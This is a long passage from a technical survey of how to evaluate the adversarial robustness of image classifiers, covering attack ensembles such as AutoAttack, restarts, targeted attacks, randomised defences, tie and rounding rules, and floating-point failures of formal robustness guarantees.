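The index gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance in the comparison, so it still involves a choice of budget. Some of these budgets may be large enough to change what a picture shows. A network that keeps its original prediction may then be wrong, but this still raises its score. Adding a very robust network to the comparison also lowers the scores of the others.

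A fixed budget makes results easy to compare, and it is the right choice when the attacker's limit is known. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, the relevant measure is robust accuracy at 8/255, not at 30/255. But few published evaluations start from such a limit, and Scionis and colleagues call the usual choice arbitrary. When nobody can justify a particular budget, a ranking that reverses at a slightly larger one is weak evidence that one network is more robust.

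The curve can also reveal a failed attack. Robust accuracy should fall to zero once the budget is large enough to turn any image into one of another class. In the MNIST experiment, DeepFool still left robust accuracy at 84.8% at an L2 budget of 3.0, when the true figure was zero. An evaluator who looked only at a budget of 1.0 would have seen 94.8% and had less reason to suspect that the attack had failed.

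The best practice is therefore to report the curve over the range where labels stay the same, and to mark on it a budget chosen before seeing the results. This takes little compute, because a minimum-norm attack gives every point on the curve in one run, whereas AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries per image at a single budget on the held-out networks. In L∞, it is worth also running AutoAttack at the marked budget, because it found slightly more errors there than the minimum-norm ensembles.

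## Combining attacks and checking that the search was strong enough

No single attack finds every error, so evaluators usually run several and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs correctly. Attack A finds errors for inputs 1 to 4, and attack B finds errors for inputs 3 to 6. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they find errors for six inputs, so the combined robust accuracy is 40%.

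Write a(x) for the point that attack a returns when it starts from input x. The combined robust accuracy is

average over x of [ min over a of 1{f(a(x)) = y} ],

so an input counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Some evaluators instead report the accuracy under the most successful single attack, which is

min over a of [ average over x of 1{f(a(x)) = y} ].

The combined figure is never higher than the single-attack figure, so it is at least as tight a bound on the true robust accuracy. Readers can't calculate it from the separate accuracies. If A and B each leave 60% accuracy, the combined figure could be anything from 60%, if they succeed on the same inputs, to 20%, if they never succeed on the same input. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining results for each input, though they note that the best single attack often gives a figure very close to the combined one.

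Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts of known ones and found that none was best at every budget. As a reference for the best possible attack, they used the lowest accuracy that any single attack reached at each budget, without combining attacks input by input. In the ten-input example their reference would be 60%, and combining the same attacks for each input could give a lower accuracy. The combined curve in *AttackBench* avoids this problem by using the smallest distance found for each image.

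*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) also defines the worst case as the lowest accuracy over a set of attacks. Taken literally, this definition would also give 60% in the example.

### AutoAttack's four stages

AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built, runs four attacks in a fixed order, with settings that stay the same for every network.

| Stage | Attack | Effort per image |
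|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | one run of 100 steps |
| 2 | Auto-PGD on a targeted logit ratio | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
| 4 | Square Attack | up to 5,000 queries |

Square Attack uses the network's outputs but no gradients, so it can find errors in networks whose gradients point in useless directions. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if this improves the loss. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

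The next table shows robust accuracy for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. Each network is named after its developers. The first three are CIFAR-10 networks, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255, and the last is an MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3.

| Network | Stage 1 alone | Stage 2 alone | Stage 3 alone | Stage 4 alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
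| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jang (MNIST) | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

The combined figure is at most 2.2 points below the best single attack, which fits the remark by Carlini and colleagues. But the best attack differs from network to network, and using the wrong one can make a network look far more robust than it is. On Xiao's network, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made. Across all 49 networks in the study, the largest gap to the best attack was 89 points for stage 1, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack, but less than 12 for stage 2. An ensemble is mainly useful because the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which attack will work.

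AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of the developers' result, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

Once one attack finds an adversarial example for an image, later attacks skip that image. This saves a lot of computing time without changing the combined accuracy. In the ten-input example, if A runs first, it supplies the adversarial examples for inputs 1 to 4, and B supplies those for 5 and 6. If B runs first, it supplies the examples for 3 to 6, and A supplies those for 1 and 2. The accuracy is 40% either way, apart from small differences due to random starting points, but the adversarial examples for inputs 3 and 4 come from whichever attack runs first.

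This argument assumes that the network classifies each image on its own. Wang's classifier instead compares each image with class averages computed partly from the other images in the batch, so removing an image or replacing it with an adversarial version can change the predictions for the rest. The order of the attacks could therefore affect the result, and the evaluator has to specify which other images are in the batch.

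### How much each stage adds

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors AutoAttack found after each stage on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the L∞ results at a budget of 8/255 for a standard adversarially trained network and for one that uses Xiao's defence, in which each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, which obfuscates the gradients, so an attack can no longer use them to find the right direction. Query counts are averages per image, and a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

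| Stages run | Success, standard network | Queries | Success, obfuscated gradients | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| 1 and 2 | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| 1 to 3 | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| All four | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

The success rates are shares of all 1,000 images. The paper doesn't specify whether they include images that the network got wrong before the attack, but they almost certainly do. Croce and Hein measured 79.28% accuracy on unmodified images for Xiao's defence, so an attack could cause new errors on only about 79% of images, which is less than the reported 86.5%. The success rates are therefore one minus robust accuracy, which gives the two networks robust accuracies of 67.8% and 13.5%.

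On the standard network, the last two stages used 78% of the queries and found nothing new. On two other robust networks, they broke at most one more image in 1,000. FAB was only run on images that the first two stages had failed to break, so these results don't show that it is a weak attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB on its own was within about a percentage point of targeted Auto-PGD on most CIFAR-10 networks.

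Melis and colleagues suggest running only the two Auto-PGD stages on standard robust networks and keeping the full ensemble for networks suspected of obfuscated gradients. But the gradient-free stage, Square Attack, is one of the main ways to discover obfuscated gradients. Evaluators can avoid most of the extra computation by running it on a sample of the surviving images. On the network with obfuscated gradients, Square Attack broke 109 of the 244 remaining images, so a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have included at least one of those 109.

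The advice also may not apply beyond CIFAR-10. On all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack did at least as well as any of the gradient attacks. For Jang's network, stopping after the Auto-PGD stages could have overstated robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

### Random restarts

Repeating an attack from new random starting points is the simplest way to build an ensemble. If each run independently finds an input's error with probability p, then k runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1, this probability is 65% with 10 runs and 99.5% with 50.

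Averaging accuracy over the runs, instead of combining them input by input, would lose the benefit of repeated runs. If every input has an error that each run independently finds with probability 0.1, the average accuracy stays at 90% however many runs there are, while the combined accuracy after ten runs is about 35%.

Restarts help much less if p is close to zero, as on the MNIST network where PGD missed many nearby errors even with 10,000 restarts. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have worked well in earlier studies. If ten restarts barely change the result, a different loss or a different kind of attack is probably a better use of computing time than another hundred restarts.

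A random start also doesn't replace repeated runs. Melis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with and without random starting points, using the same number of runs. On the three robust networks, the success rate typically changed by 0.1 points or less, and it did not always increase. The experiment shows that a single run can start from the unmodified image with little loss, but it doesn't measure the benefit of restarts.

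### Which wrong class to aim for

A targeted attack can give quite different results depending on how the evaluator chooses the target class. Carlini and Wagner distinguished a best case, which uses the wrong class that is easiest for the attacker, an average case, which uses a random wrong class, and a worst case, which uses the hardest one.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture of a cat, and the smallest perturbation that changes the label is 4/255 for dog, 9/255 for ship and 14/255 for truck, the only other classes. At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeds if it targets the easiest class (the best case), succeeds one time in three if it picks the target at random (the average case), and fails if it targets the hardest class (the worst case). Only the best case matches adversarial risk, which counts any misclassification within the budget.

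The average and worst cases are useful when a particular mistake matters, such as a detector labelling a malicious program as harmless, but they make a defence look stronger than it is against errors in general. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that papers proposing attacks usually report targeted results, while papers proposing defences usually report untargeted ones. Each is the stronger claim, because an attack that forces a chosen wrong class also causes an error, and a network that resists every untargeted attack also resists every targeted one. The original evaluation of adversarial logit pairing departed from this practice by using random target classes.

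An evaluator can find the best case for the attacker by targeting each wrong class in turn. Croce and Hein compared this with five random restarts of an untargeted attack, using the logit-ratio loss for both. The targeted version gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. It also used nine runs instead of five, which may explain some of the smaller differences. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually gave slightly lower accuracy.

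CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, and AutoAttack targets all of them. For ImageNet, it targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the starting input and does not target the other 990. An error that leads to one of those 990 classes can go unnoticed unless another stage finds it.

### Classifiers that make random choices

Some defences add random noise to the input or pick one of several networks at random each time they classify an image. The same image can then get different labels on different calls, so a single wrong answer is not enough to determine whether the classifier is robust at that point. The evaluator has to estimate the probability q(x′) that the classifier misclassifies the point x′.

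How much a given q matters depends on how often an attacker may try. If the calls are independent and the attacker submits the same point k times, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

A model that is wrong on 10% of calls has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 calls, or 27% if the system locks the attacker out after three attempts. The description of the threat should therefore include the number of attempts, along with the norm and the budget. For a single attempt, the usual measure is the expected accuracy at the worst point in the allowed region, averaged over the test inputs.

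Randomness in the classifier can make an evaluation too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. An attack with 100 steps calls the classifier at least 100 times. If the evaluator counts any wrong answer along the way, even an unmodified image that the classifier gets wrong 10% of the time would almost always count as a successful attack. To avoid this, the evaluator should first let the attack choose a point and then measure the error rate at that point with new calls.

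Choosing the best of several attacks raises a similar problem. For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein took, for each image, the attack with the lowest average accuracy over five runs. If three attacks all return points with a true error rate of 10%, the highest of the three measured rates will average about 21%, and the excess comes entirely from picking the highest. The bias is smaller on most real images, since the classifier is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on them. Using separate calls to the classifier to choose the attack and to measure its success would remove the bias.

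The search also becomes harder, because the gradient changes from call to call. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in Auto-PGD and left out FAB, because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the error. In all nine of their tests of randomised defences, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points.

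Averaging can still miss errors. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studies classifiers that pick one of several networks at random. For example, two classifiers might each be used half the time and have scores 0.8 − a and 0.8 − b, where (a, b) is the perturbation and a negative score means an error. With an L2 budget of 1, the perturbation (1, 0) fools the first classifier, so the expected accuracy falls to 50%. But an attack that maximises the average cross-entropy moves diagonally to (0.71, 0.71), where both scores are still 0.09. Neither classifier is fooled, so the evaluator records an accuracy of 100%.

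Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that such attacks can fail in this way even on linear classifiers. Their own attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if the expected accuracy does not rise. The usual attack made an ensemble of two CIFAR-10 networks seem about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Under the new attack, the ensemble was less robust than the single network for all five network designs they tried.

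### Signs of a weak search

Several tests that need little computation can show that an attack has missed errors. The easiest is to double the number of steps. If robust accuracy drops noticeably, the original run was too short. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. AutoAttack's last stage is gradient-free and stops at 5,000 queries, so it can easily be too short for a difficult network.

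A gradient-free attack provides another check. Gradient attacks have strictly more information, so they should succeed on nearly every image where a gradient-free attack does. The comparison should be made image by image, because two attacks can have the same overall success rate but succeed on different images. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying random perturbations, with a few hundred thousand points for each of about a hundred images. If these cause errors that the main attack missed, the main attack needs improvement.

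Raising the budget should never lower an attack's success rate. If robust accuracy stays high at very large budgets, the attack has probably failed, as DeepFool did on MNIST. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey picture. A deterministic classifier gives that picture one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence paper that reported nearly 40% at this budget, and they considered this a clear sign that misleading gradients had stopped the attack.

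AutoAttack automates some of these checks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, describe a warning that appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based stages. They added it because Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao's network by more than 10 points. Running the attack 30 times instead of once reduced that network's accuracy further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. When the paper appeared, this was the only network on the leaderboard with the warning.

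Other warnings appear when a classifier is of a kind for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that make random choices, have zero gradients almost everywhere or run an optimisation procedure for each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard test works well for all of these, and that many such defences make the attack harder without making the network much more robust.

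The final figure can be close to the true one even when a gradient-free attack beats the gradient attacks, which is a warning sign. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, the gradient-free Square Attack left an accuracy of 93.97%, while the best gradient attack left 94.88%. AutoAttack, the full ensemble, left 93.96%. A formal proof showed that the true figure was at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 points.

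The absence of a warning is also weak evidence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that hides useful gradients. Gradient-free attacks were partly effective against a single network of this kind, but not against an ensemble that chose among several at random. By the paper's estimate, the accuracy of such ensembles under AutoAttack is nearly as high as that of the best defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but virtually zero under attacks designed for them. An evaluator can detect this problem by fixing the random choice and attacking again. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for every randomised defence, because an attack that fails even without the randomness is probably faulty.

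### Attacks fitted to the defence

The most demanding check is an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence based on how it works. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using only well-known techniques, even though almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all 13.

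The researchers chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence would fail. But they reported results for every defence they selected, and the developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked. This is strong evidence that adaptive evaluation by a defence's own developers isn't enough to establish a robustness figure.

A standard ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, exposed most of the error in the reported robustness of Xiao's defence, but its own estimate was still far too high. The developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with the same defence using gradients averaged over 20,000 small random changes to the input, which reduced its accuracy to 0.16%.

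Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A practical compromise is to run AutoAttack on every network and reserve hand-designed attacks for unusual designs, such as those that trigger a warning or contain steps that block gradients. Ordinary adversarially trained networks need hand-designed attacks less, since very different attacks tend to give nearly the same accuracy on them.

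Wang's recent classifier does need this work. It assigns each image to a class before computing the class averages, and a tiny change to the input can make this assignment jump. Wang therefore built adversarial examples against two smoother stand-ins for the classifier, tested them on the real one and also ran Square Attack. The new classifier's robust accuracy was between 0.4 and 5.6 points higher than that of the original networks. But the original networks have no such jumps, so gradient attacks can work on them directly, while the new classifier faced these attacks mainly through the stand-ins. A weaker attack on the new classifier could explain a gain of one or two points, and ruling this out would take an independent adaptive attack.

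## Ties, rounding and the choice among several adversarial examples

In the two-input example with an L∞ budget of 0.2, the classifier's score is positive everywhere in the allowed region except at the corner (−0.2, −0.2), where it is zero and the two classes tie. The classifier is therefore robust at this budget if a tie counts as correct, but not if it counts as an error. It is not robust at any larger budget under either convention.

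Exact ties are rare when logits vary continuously, but a faulty network can produce them on every input. If a network gives every class the same logit for every input, its accuracy depends entirely on how the evaluation code treats ties.

| Tie rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first class in the list wins | 10% |
| A tie counts as correct | 100% |
| A tie counts as an error | 0% |

No attack can alter these figures, because the logits never change. An evaluator who counts ties as correct would therefore report perfect robustness for a useless network.

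The argmax functions in NumPy and PyTorch return the position of the highest value, or the first such position if there is a tie. TensorFlow's documentation doesn't guarantee which of the tied positions its function returns. With a first-position rule, measured robustness can depend on how the classes are numbered.

Ties are more common when a classifier counts votes, since whole numbers tie easily. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, combine many small models that each use different features, so changing one feature can change at most one vote. The lowest-numbered class wins ties, and their guarantee takes this into account. If class 0 leads class 1 by seven votes to five, one changed vote can at worst produce a 6–6 tie, which class 0 wins, so the prediction is safe against any change to one feature. If class 1 leads class 0 by seven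 votes to five, the tie goes to class 0, so there is no such guarantee.

Attack papers also treat ties differently. Carlini and Wagner count a tie as a successful attack. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, assume that no two classes have equal scores. They define a network as robust if the true class has the highest score everywhere in the region, and an attack as successful if another class has the highest score. If the lowest margin is exactly zero, the network is not robust by this definition, but there is no adversarial example either.

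Counting a tie as an error is the better default for measuring robustness, because the result doesn't depend on the order of the classes and a network can't score higher by producing ties. If the system in use has its own tie rule, the evaluator should follow that instead. Reporting how many inputs had a lowest margin of exactly zero also helps, because the rule makes no difference if there were none.

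### Stepping past the boundary

Minimum-norm attacks produce ties more often than other attacks because they are designed to reach the decision boundary. In the two-input example, DeepFool's last step enlarges the perturbation by 2%. This moves its L2 result from (−0.24, −0.08), where the score is zero, to (−0.245, −0.082), where the score is −0.016 and the prediction is wrong under any tie rule. The measured distance rises from 0.253 to 0.258.

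The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, usually called confidence, that makes the wrong class win by a chosen amount. In the form given in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020), the attack's penalty then lasts until the wrong class leads by that amount, instead of disappearing as soon as the classes tie. In the two-input example, requiring a lead of 0.1 increases the smallest L2 distance from 0.253 to 0.285, so evaluators measuring distances should keep the required lead small.

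### Rounding to whole pixel levels

A digital image usually stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attacks treat pixel values as continuous and return fractions. Bonnet and colleagues looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences in 2019. In 88% of them, the attack's output was not a valid digital image.

Rounding an adversarial example can undo the attack. Suppose the two inputs in the example can change only in steps of 0.1. DeepFool's point, (−0.245, −0.082), rounds to (−0.2, −0.1), where the score is 0.1 and the prediction is correct again. The point (−0.3, 0) has a score of −0.1, so the model still makes an error at an L2 distance of 0.3.

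Bonnet and colleagues use this freedom to repair attacks. They round each pixel value up or down, using the classifier's gradient to look for a combination that keeps the image misclassified and the distance small. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) lets a change of 1.3 levels become 0, 1, 2 or 3 instead of just 1 or 2. Carlini and Wagner first round to the nearest level, then search the neighbouring whole-number images if rounding spoils the attack. They report success rates for the rounded images.

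The effect of rounding depends on the size of the perturbation. Rounding removes an FGSM step smaller than half a level and enlarges a step between half a level and one level to a full level. For perturbations in random directions, Bonnet and colleagues calculated that rounding shrinks the average perturbation if its mean squared change is below about 0.08 levels squared per pixel value. For a colour image 299 pixels wide and high, this threshold corresponds to an L2 size of about 0.57 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

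Rounding slightly increases the L2 size of larger perturbations, adding about 1/12 of a squared level per pixel value to the squared size. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of L2 size 0.5 would grow to about 0.504, exceeding a budget of 0.5. An evaluator should therefore recheck both the prediction and the size after rounding.

Researchers disagree about how much rounding weakens adversarial examples. Bonnet and colleagues say that simple rounding almost always removes the classifier's error, while Carlini and Wagner expect it to make the adversarial example only slightly worse. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) found that rounding raised the average L2 distance and the number of queries only slightly, but its attack rounds after every update, so later updates can correct for the damage. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) defines adversarial examples as images with whole-number pixel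 values, because recent attacks make such small changes that rounding affects them a lot.

The usual L∞ evaluations are much less sensitive to rounding. An FGSM step of 8/255 moves each pixel by exactly eight levels, so its result needs no rounding. Rounding also can't push a perturbation beyond an L∞ budget that is a whole number of levels.

Whether to require images with whole-number pixel values depends on what the attacker can do. The rules of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks let attackers feed arbitrary 32-bit values to the network. Bonnet and colleagues object that a real attacker would usually have to submit an image file. Whole-number images are a subset of the continuous allowed region, so the adversarial risk from an attacker limited to them cannot be higher than from one who can use the whole region.

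### Floating-point errors in formal guarantees

The sign of a score near zero can depend on the order in which a computer does the arithmetic, because 0.8 and 0.2 have no exact binary form and the computer rounds again after most operations. The score at (−0.2, −0.2) is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 − 0.2. In 64-bit arithmetic, evaluating this from left to right gives about −6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which counts as a misclassification. Subtracting the single 0.2 first gives exactly 0, a tie.

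Jia and Rinard used such differences to break the guarantees of Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find a point with almost the lowest margin in the allowed region, and made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that point until the real network misclassified it.

The researchers tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out, with between 8 and 32 of the 64 images affected depending on the method. The same image can therefore be adversarial on one computer and not on another. But the researchers chose each image's brightness to make the guarantee as fragile as possible, so these results don't measure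 how often guarantees fail on ordinary test images.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, left the test images unchanged and chose the radius instead. They took tiny steps to find an adversarial example, measured its L2 distance and used a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to that distance. For an ordinary MNIST network, a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). Each radius was set to the distance of a known error, so the failure rate should be much lower at a budget chosen in advance.

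The researchers also attacked linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. On pairs of MNIST digits, up to 23.24% of attacks on a classifier seemed to break the guarantee when they measured the perturbation's size in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The highest rate fell to 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the size, so rounding in the measured size probably caused most of the apparent failures.

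Subtracting a small constant from the certified radius does not always offset rounding error. Jin and colleagues constructed a case with inputs in the billions where the rounding error in the radius reached about 1,000. They instead used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. Taking the lower end of the radius's range as the certified radius stopped all their attacks on random linear classifiers.

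Floating-point errors can also cause large failures at ordinary input sizes. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and predicts the most common class. If that class has probability at least p > 1/2 under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a theorem guarantees that the prediction stays the same within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

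Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that breaks the guarantee of randomized smoothing. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and outputs 1 if the result equals the original input. It output 1 for essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. But it output 1 for only 46% of noisy copies of 0, so the smoothed prediction changes at a distance of 0.82, inside that radius.

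A similar trick produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, each of which had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. These classifiers were designed to fail. For the ordinary networks tested, a corrected procedure gave very similar certificates with almost no extra computation. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer has a reason to cheat, and the corrected procedure removes that danger.

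### Which adversarial example to keep

An input with one adversarial example usually has many. The next table compares four ways of choosing among them in the two-input example, at an L∞ budget of 0.25. The first error found comes from PGD with steps of 0.07, and the random error is one possible draw. The last column shows the result of trying the same perturbation on another classifier, whose score is 0.9 + 3a + b.

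| Choice | Perturbation | L2 size | Confidence in wrong class | Other classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest in L2, enlarged by 2% | (−0.245, −0.082) | 0.258 | 50.4% | 0.08 |
| First found | (−0.21, −0.21) | 0.297 | 51.0% | 0.06 |
| Random | (−0.23, −0.19) | 0.298 | 52.0% | 0.02 |
| Highest loss | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.354 | 55.0% | −0.10 |

Whichever adversarial example is chosen, it counts as one error, so the measured adversarial risk is the same, but other figures change. The highest-loss example is 37% further from the starting input than the nearest one, and it is the only one that transfers to the other classifier. The choice also affects how likely the adversarial examples are under the distribution of real inputs.

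An evaluator should therefore choose an example that suits the measurement. Average distances should be calculated from the nearest misclassified example found for each input, because a loss-maximising attack tends to use the whole budget even when a smaller change would cause an error. Transfer rates are comparable only if the evaluator selects the examples in the same way for every model.

Several perturbations can tie for the highest loss. Suppose the second input has a weight of zero, so the score is 0.8 + 3a, and the L∞ budget is 0.3. The score reaches its minimum of −0.1 when a is −0.3, for any b between −0.3 and 0.3. These infinitely many perturbations have the same loss, but their L2 sizes range from 0.3 to 0.424. FGSM leaves b at zero because the gradient with respect to b is zero, while PGD with a random start keeps its starting value of b. Two evaluators can therefore report different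 average L2 distances for the same classifier and loss.

The adversarial examples chosen for different inputs can also be connected. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that have no fixed perturbation budget but include a penalty proportional to the squared L2 distance from the input. Swapping the adversarial examples of two inputs from the same class leaves the total loss unchanged, so if both examples were already optimal, the swap can't reduce the total squared distance.

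For example, suppose a search moves an input at 0 to 3 and an input at 1 to 2. The squared distances add up to 9 + 1 = 10, but swapping the endpoints would reduce the total to 4 + 4 = 8. At least one of the searches must have missed a closer point. Abdollahpoorrstam and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which ordinary gradient ascent fails this test. The test doesn't work with a fixed budget, because all perturbations within the limit are then equally acceptable, whatever their length.

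### When the risk and the choice are well defined

An average distance over random inputs is defined only if the rule for choosing adversarial examples is measurable, meaning that for every Borel set, the inputs that the rule sends into that set have a well-defined probability. Borel sets are the sets that can be built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

A rule can fail this condition when many perturbations are equally good, although no practical attack produces such a rule. In the zero-weight example, the rule could choose b = 0.3 for inputs in a non-measurable set and b = −0.3 for all others. Every choice would be a valid adversarial example, but the average value of b would be undefined.

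Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that if the inputs that cause errors form a Borel set, there is a measurable rule for choosing adversarial examples that stays within the budget and finds an error wherever there is one. They also prove that, for a general loss, a measurable rule can reach the highest loss if the loss is upper semi-continuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby.

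The 0-1 error of a continuous network meets this condition if ties count as errors. If ties count as correct, there may be no nearest error, as in the two-input example, where every error has another one slightly closer to the starting input.

The adversarial risk itself can be undefined for a strange enough classifier. It is the probability of the expanded error set, which contains every starting input within the budget of an error. Pydi and Jog show that this expanded set may not be Borel even if the original error set is. Their example uses L2 distance in three dimensions:

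1. Take a Borel set in a flat square whose shadow on one side of the square is not Borel. Such sets are known to exist.
2. Bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius ε, with that side parallel to the cylinder's axis. The bent set is still Borel, and it becomes the set of errors.
3. A point on the axis is exactly ε from the part of the half-cylinder directly around it and further from everything else. An attacker starting there can reach an error only if that position is in the shadow.
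4. The vulnerable points on the axis therefore form a copy of the shadow. If the expanded set were Borel, this copy would be too, which is a contradiction.

Pydi and Jog prove that assigning probabilities to a larger family of sets makes the risk well defined for every Borel error set. This is unnecessary for an ordinary continuous network, because its error set is open or closed if all ties count the same way, and the expansion of such a set is Borel.

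They also compare three definitions of adversarial risk for a given budget:

- **Set expansion:** the probability of the expanded error set, which is the definition used so far.
- **Transport map:** the highest error rate that an attacker can cause with a measurable rule that moves each input to one point within the budget.
- **Coupling:** the highest error rate when the attacker may also choose at random between several points for the same input.

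For a Borel error set, the set-expansion, transport-map and coupling definitions give the same adversarial risk. A coupling lets the attacker choose at random, but the attacker can still cause an error only if the starting input is within the budget of the error set, so the coupling risk can't exceed the set-expansion risk. The measurable rule described above finds an error for every such input, so a transport map reaches the same value. Random choices can't raise the risk further because each of these inputs already counts as a full error.

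A related definition counts an input as vulnerable if errors occur at distances arbitrarily close to the budget, even if none lies within it. At a budget of 0.2, this definition would count the two-input example as vulnerable even if ties were correct. Pydi and Jog prove that the two definitions give the same adversarial risk when the inputs have a probability density, because the points whose distance from the error set exactly equals the budget have zero volume. A finite test set has no density, so the tie rule can still change a measured result.

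### Different classifiers with the same lowest risk

Several classifiers can share the lowest possible adversarial risk, just as one input can have several equally good adversarial examples. In an example from *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024), inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the positive class has probability 1/4 for inputs up to 0 and 3/4 above 0. The classifier predicts "positive" above some threshold t.

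With a budget ε of at most 1/3, every threshold t from −ε to ε gives the same adversarial risk, 1/4 + 3ε/4, and no classifier can do better. The ordinary error is 1/4 + |t|/4. At a budget of 0.2, the thresholds 0 and 0.2 both have an adversarial risk of 40%, but their ordinary errors are 25% and 30%.

In another of Frank's examples, a rare class makes up 10% of the data and occupies the interval from −0.25 to 0.25. The common class is spread evenly over the rest of the range from −1 to 1. At a budget of 0.15, always predicting the common class gives the lowest possible adversarial risk, 10%. Predicting the rare class between −0.1 and 0.1 leaves that risk unchanged but reduces the ordinary error from 10% to 6%. (Frank's formula gives a reduction four times as large, which can't be right because it exceeds the rare class's entire share of the data.)

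Predicting the rare class on any part of that middle interval, however irregular, also gives the lowest adversarial risk. Frank therefore treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every classifier that mixes their predictions where they disagree is also optimal. By this standard, the classifiers in the rare-class example are equivalent, but those with different thresholds are not. Finely alternating between the predictions of the classifiers with thresholds −0.2 and 0.2 would raise the adversarial risk from 40% to 55%, because an attacker could then reach either prediction from anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4.

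## Measuring what share of the allowed perturbations cause errors

In the two-input example with an L∞ budget of 0.25, the classifier is wrong only in a triangle at the bottom-left corner of the allowed region. The triangle has an area of ½ × 0.067 × 0.2 = 0.0067 and the whole region has an area of 0.25. The classifier therefore misclassifies 2.7% of the region, but the input still counts as a full error in the adversarial risk.

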